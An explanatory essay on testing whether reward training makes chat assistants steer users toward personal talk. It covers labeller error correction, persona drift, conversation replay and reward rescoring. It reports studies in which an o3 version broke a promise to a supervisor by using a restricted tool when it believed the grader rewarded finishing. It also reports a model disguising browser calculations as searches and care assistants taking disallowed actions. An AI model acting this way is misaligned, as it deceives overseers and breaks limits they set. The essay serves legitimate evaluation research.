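No company will have people read 20,000 turns, so a language model will probably do the labelling. Its sensitivity is the share of real openings it catches, and its specificity is the share of ordinary turns it correctly leaves alone. Suppose these are 80% and 99%. A standard correction recovers the true rate:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

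$$\text{old: } \frac{0.010 + 0.99 - 1}{0.80 + 0.99 - 1} = 0 \qquad\qquad \text{new: } \frac{0.018 + 0.99 - 1}{0.80 + 0.99 - 1} \approx 0.010$$

Correcting for the labeller's errors changes the rates to 0% for the old version and about 1.0% for the new one. A labeller with 99% specificity wrongly flags about 100 of 10,000 ordinary turns, which accounts for every turn it flagged in the old version. The new version has about 101 real openings in 10,000 turns. The labeller catches 81 of them and wrongly flags 99 other turns, so more than half of its flags are mistakes.

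The old version's 0% is an estimate, so that version may still sometimes start personal talk. If the labeller had flagged slightly fewer turns, the formula would have given a negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same correction to estimate how often reviewers make similar points, sets negative rates to zero. It also calculates its margin of error by repeatedly resampling whole papers along with the labeller's error rates. A steering study could resample whole users instead of papers.

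Margins of error can be large when the behaviour is rare. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that includes uncertainty about the labeller. If people had checked the labeller on 1,000 ordinary turns and 100 real openings, the new version's true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.9%, even before grouping by user. Nearly all the uncertainty about the labeller comes from its specificity, so most of the checks should be on ordinary turns. It would take less work for people to read all 280 flagged turns and remove the false alarms.

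The difference between the versions is more stable than either rate. If the labeller makes the same mistakes on both, its false alarms cancel and the corrected difference is 0.8 divided by 0.79, or about 1.0 percentage point. But a new version often has a different style. If its ordinary replies are merely warmer, and the labeller mistakes 1.8% of them for personal openings instead of 1.0%, the whole measured increase is labelling error.

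Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that assuming a labeller has the same error rates on two models can reverse a conclusion. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.79 for the labeller here. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. A correction that assumed equal error rates gave high confidence that the less accurate model was the more accurate one. People therefore need to check the labeller separately on each version, without knowing which version wrote the reply. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) adds that the checked turns should be sampled the same way as the main data, because error rates on conveniently chosen examples may be quite different.

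A labeller that finds no steering may have missed it. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that model judges found only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in a company's multi-turn conversations. If a labeller flags nothing, no formula can recover the true rate from its results. Researchers can measure how much it misses by inserting personal questions into real replies and counting how many it catches.

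### Other reasons the count might rise

Even if the increase survives all this, users may have changed rather than the assistant. If more people mention a hard week when they ask for a formula, more replies will acknowledge it. The assistant's register is especially likely to follow the user's. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) ran ten-turn conversations in which one model played a user who pushed a value such as security or personal freedom. The assistants' values, measured from their internal activity, generally moved toward the user's. When the researchers also pushed the assistant toward an opposing value, early effects that looked successful often faded or reversed, so a study that counts only the first few turns could be misleading.

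A new feature can have the same effect. An assistant with a memory may ask about someone's job interview because the user mentioned it last week, and a voice mode may attract people who want to chat. Exams and holidays also change what people ask about. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) found that rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. Edits to the system prompt may explain some of that variation. In a simple before-and-after comparison, such changes could easily look like an effect of training.

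Models also drift, gradually departing from their task, without any reward for a particular topic. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured how far several open models' word choices diverged from those of GPT-4.1 while the models played customers with a goal, such as changing a flight. The divergence levelled off, and restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 generally reduced it. If a reminder of the budget stops an assistant from asking about feelings, the assistant may have lost track of the task. This is only a hint, because a reminder could also suppress a rewarded habit.

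### Drift in persona and in care sessions

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that a topic can change an assistant's manner. The researchers had three open models play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a poet and a ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity. They subtracted the average activity for the characters from the average for the ordinary assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how closely the model is behaving like its usual self.

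The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The assistants stayed close to their usual persona during coding and writing, but drifted well away from it when the user talked through emotional problems or pressed them on AI self-awareness. The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one.

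An unusual register in an emotional conversation may therefore be a response to what the user just wrote. The simulated users had assigned subjects, so the experiment can't show whether a model would start therapy talk on its own. But it suggests how steering could make drift worse, because when a model asks about feelings, the user's answer is the kind of message that moves the model away from its usual persona.

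The axis could also help measure register without a model judge, but only for people with access to the model's internal activity. Lu and colleagues found a similar direction in models that had not yet been trained as assistants, so training on user reactions can't have created all of it.

*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines departures from a written protocol rather than from a persona. Eighty people aged 65 or over talked to ARC, a voice assistant running on GPT-4o, in sessions about subjects such as memory, exercise and social life. Each session had its own protocol, so the researchers knew what the assistant was supposed to do. They counted a turn as drift if it strayed from the goal, did something the session did not allow, crossed a boundary or broke the procedure in some other way.

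In 449 sessions, the assistant drifted in 455 of its 4,338 turns (10.5%). In sessions on physical wellness, the share of turns that drifted rose from 3% in the first tenth of the conversation to 38% about two-thirds of the way through. Sessions in which people reminisced about their lives had the least drift, with an estimated rate of 0.4%. Personal subjects therefore don't always lead to drift, at least when the protocol calls for them.

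Changes of topic made up less than half of this drift. The most common kinds were actions the session did not allow and breaches of the assistant's role. Nothing in the study rewarded them, although GPT-4o's earlier training may have encouraged some. Researchers studying steering should therefore expect a fair number of stray turns from any assistant, and test whether those turns lead disproportionately to reward-rich topics.

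Three people coded 60 sessions to develop the labelling rules, and GPT-5.4-mini then labelled the rest. Its chance-corrected agreement with the human labels on 36 held-out sessions was 0.70. The drift labels were less reliable than the labels for whether the assistant had covered the required material, so the researchers treat the drift results as exploratory. They also grouped sessions by participant in their statistical models, as the worked example requires.

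### Checks on the cause

Researchers can remove most differences between users by replaying real conversations. They cut each one off after a user's message and have different versions of the assistant write the next reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million conversations to predict how often new models would misbehave. When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. Models also rarely identified the replayed conversations as tests, though they easily identified ordinary safety tests.

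For steering, the versions should come from just before and just after training on the reward. The openings should contain no personal talk, because a model may continue a subject that an earlier version raised. Pairing the replies also makes the test more sensitive. Suppose that, in 10,000 openings, only the later version raises something personal in 120, only the earlier one in 40, and both in 60. The totals are again 180 and 100, but the 120–40 split gives $z \approx 6.3$ instead of 4.8 before grouping by user.

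Replay shows what the assistant suggests but not whether the user would follow the suggestion. The replay conditions must also match the real product. OpenAI's largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 involved a behavior in which the model used the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2. The gap arose mainly because the replay setup differed from the live one.

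Running the same replay with and without the system prompt shows whether an instruction causes the habit. The outside test of ChatGPT's teasers could only leave the prompt out, but a developer can test the model from before and after reward training, each with and without the prompt. If personal questions appear only with the prompt, and equally often before and after training, the prompt is the likely cause. If they appear only with the prompt and only after training, both probably contributed.

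Researchers can also check the reward by rescoring replies with and without the personal question, as suggested earlier. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) does this for features such as jargon, keeping the replies about the same length, and compares the scores with people's preferences. *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a feature to the lower-scoring reply and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which gives stronger evidence if both changes move the score as expected. In the spreadsheet case, researchers could add "How have you been feeling lately?" to one copy of a reply and "Shall I add a chart?" to another. If the first scored higher, the extra length wouldn't explain it. OpenAI's goblin audit also compared scores for the same task, but used replies the model had already written.

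A higher score shows that the reward model favours the question, but it doesn't show that training caused the assistant to ask it. If the reward depends on later turns, researchers would have to score the rest of the conversation too.

The strongest check is to train copies of the assistant with and without the reward and assign users to them at random. Both groups then use the product in the same weeks with the same features, so a difference between them should not be due to what users wanted to discuss or to a new voice mode. Meta's test of heart reactions had this design and only needed to add a count of topic shifts to check for steering. Ideally, a company would train several copies with the reward and several without, because two training runs with the same reward can produce different habits by chance.

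| Check | Who can run it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replay before and after reward training | The developer, or anyone if both versions are public | Whether users would follow |
| Remove and restore the system prompt | Outsiders can often leave it out; usually only the developer can restore it exactly | Which training stage taught the habit |
| Score replies with and without the topic | Anyone with the reward model, usually the developer | Whether training acted on the score |
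| Withhold the reward from a random group | The developer | Steering that comes from choosing versions by retention |

Outsiders can do part of this with public conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues repeated their replay with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. The replay correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This helps outsiders compare released products, but they can't replay conversations with a version that the company never released.

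### Aiming at the grader or shaped by it

Even a perfect experiment on the reward leaves open why the model asks about feelings. Training may have strengthened the habit in a model that never considers rewards. Or the model may work out what would earn a high score from its grader, such as a reward model, and do that. The two kinds of model could produce identical logs, but the second might stop asking about feelings, or adopt a new habit, as soon as it came to believe that the grader scored something else more highly.

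*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, introduces a way to tell these apart. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards affect its behaviour. To change those beliefs, the researchers train the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that describe what the grader prefers. Telling the model in a prompt would work badly, because it might not believe the claim or might recognise a test.

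A belief about the grader alone would be ambiguous. If the documents say that the grader likes a certain style of code and the model adopts it, the model may have inferred that users like it too. The researchers therefore train two copies with opposite beliefs. In one, the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and another party $D$, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers its opposite. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the copies show the feature:

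$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader when the grader and users disagree. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and one acting from a fixed habit would have a gap near zero.

The team tested unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. In one task, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader grew during training.

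The researchers also tested the method on simple coding tasks, using three models they had trained to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. Each model followed the party it had learned to please, so the method gave the right answer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, explains that reward hacking doesn't require reward-seeking. For example, a model may have learned to skip difficult software tests without reasoning about who scores it.

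Nobody has yet published such a test for steering. It might train one copy of the assistant on documents saying that graders reward personal questions while users prefer answers that keep to the task, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. If the first copy then asked about feelings in 30% of budget conversations and the second in 4%, the assistant would be aiming at the grader's approval. If both asked in 15%, the habit would not depend on beliefs about what graders and users prefer, although reward could still have created it.

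The o3 results come from coding environments, so they don't predict the test's outcome. Højmark and colleagues say that in ordinary chat a model might rely on a general sense of what satisfies users, and think about graders only in settings that resemble its training. The test also requires fine-tuning the model, so outsiders can run it only on models whose developers allow fine-tuning.

### Privacy

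The conversations most useful for detecting steering are often the ones people least want strangers to read. The older adults in the ARC study rated their comfort with sharing or using different kinds of data from 1 to 7. Demographic details averaged 5.89, while memories from the reminiscence sessions averaged 4.59. Removing names protects privacy less in such conversations, because an account of a divorce, a job and a small town may still identify someone.

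OpenAI's replay study used only conversations from people who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, removed identifying information automatically and reported only overall rates. These protections are sensible, but excluding temporary chats and people who opt out may leave out some of the users who matter most, since people who confide in an assistant have more reason to choose either option.

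If a model labels the conversations, fewer people read them, but someone still has to check its labels. A company could ask a smaller group of users for specific permission to have people read their conversations, though the model's error rates might differ on other users' conversations.

Grouping turns by user is also difficult because it requires a record of which conversations belong to the same person. Taking one conversation per user, as Anthropic did in its study of personal guidance, avoids most of the problem but discards a lot of data. A company could instead do the counting internally and give outside researchers only two numbers for each anonymous user: the number of task turns and the number of those in which the assistant started personal talk. These are enough to calculate the standard error in the worked example.
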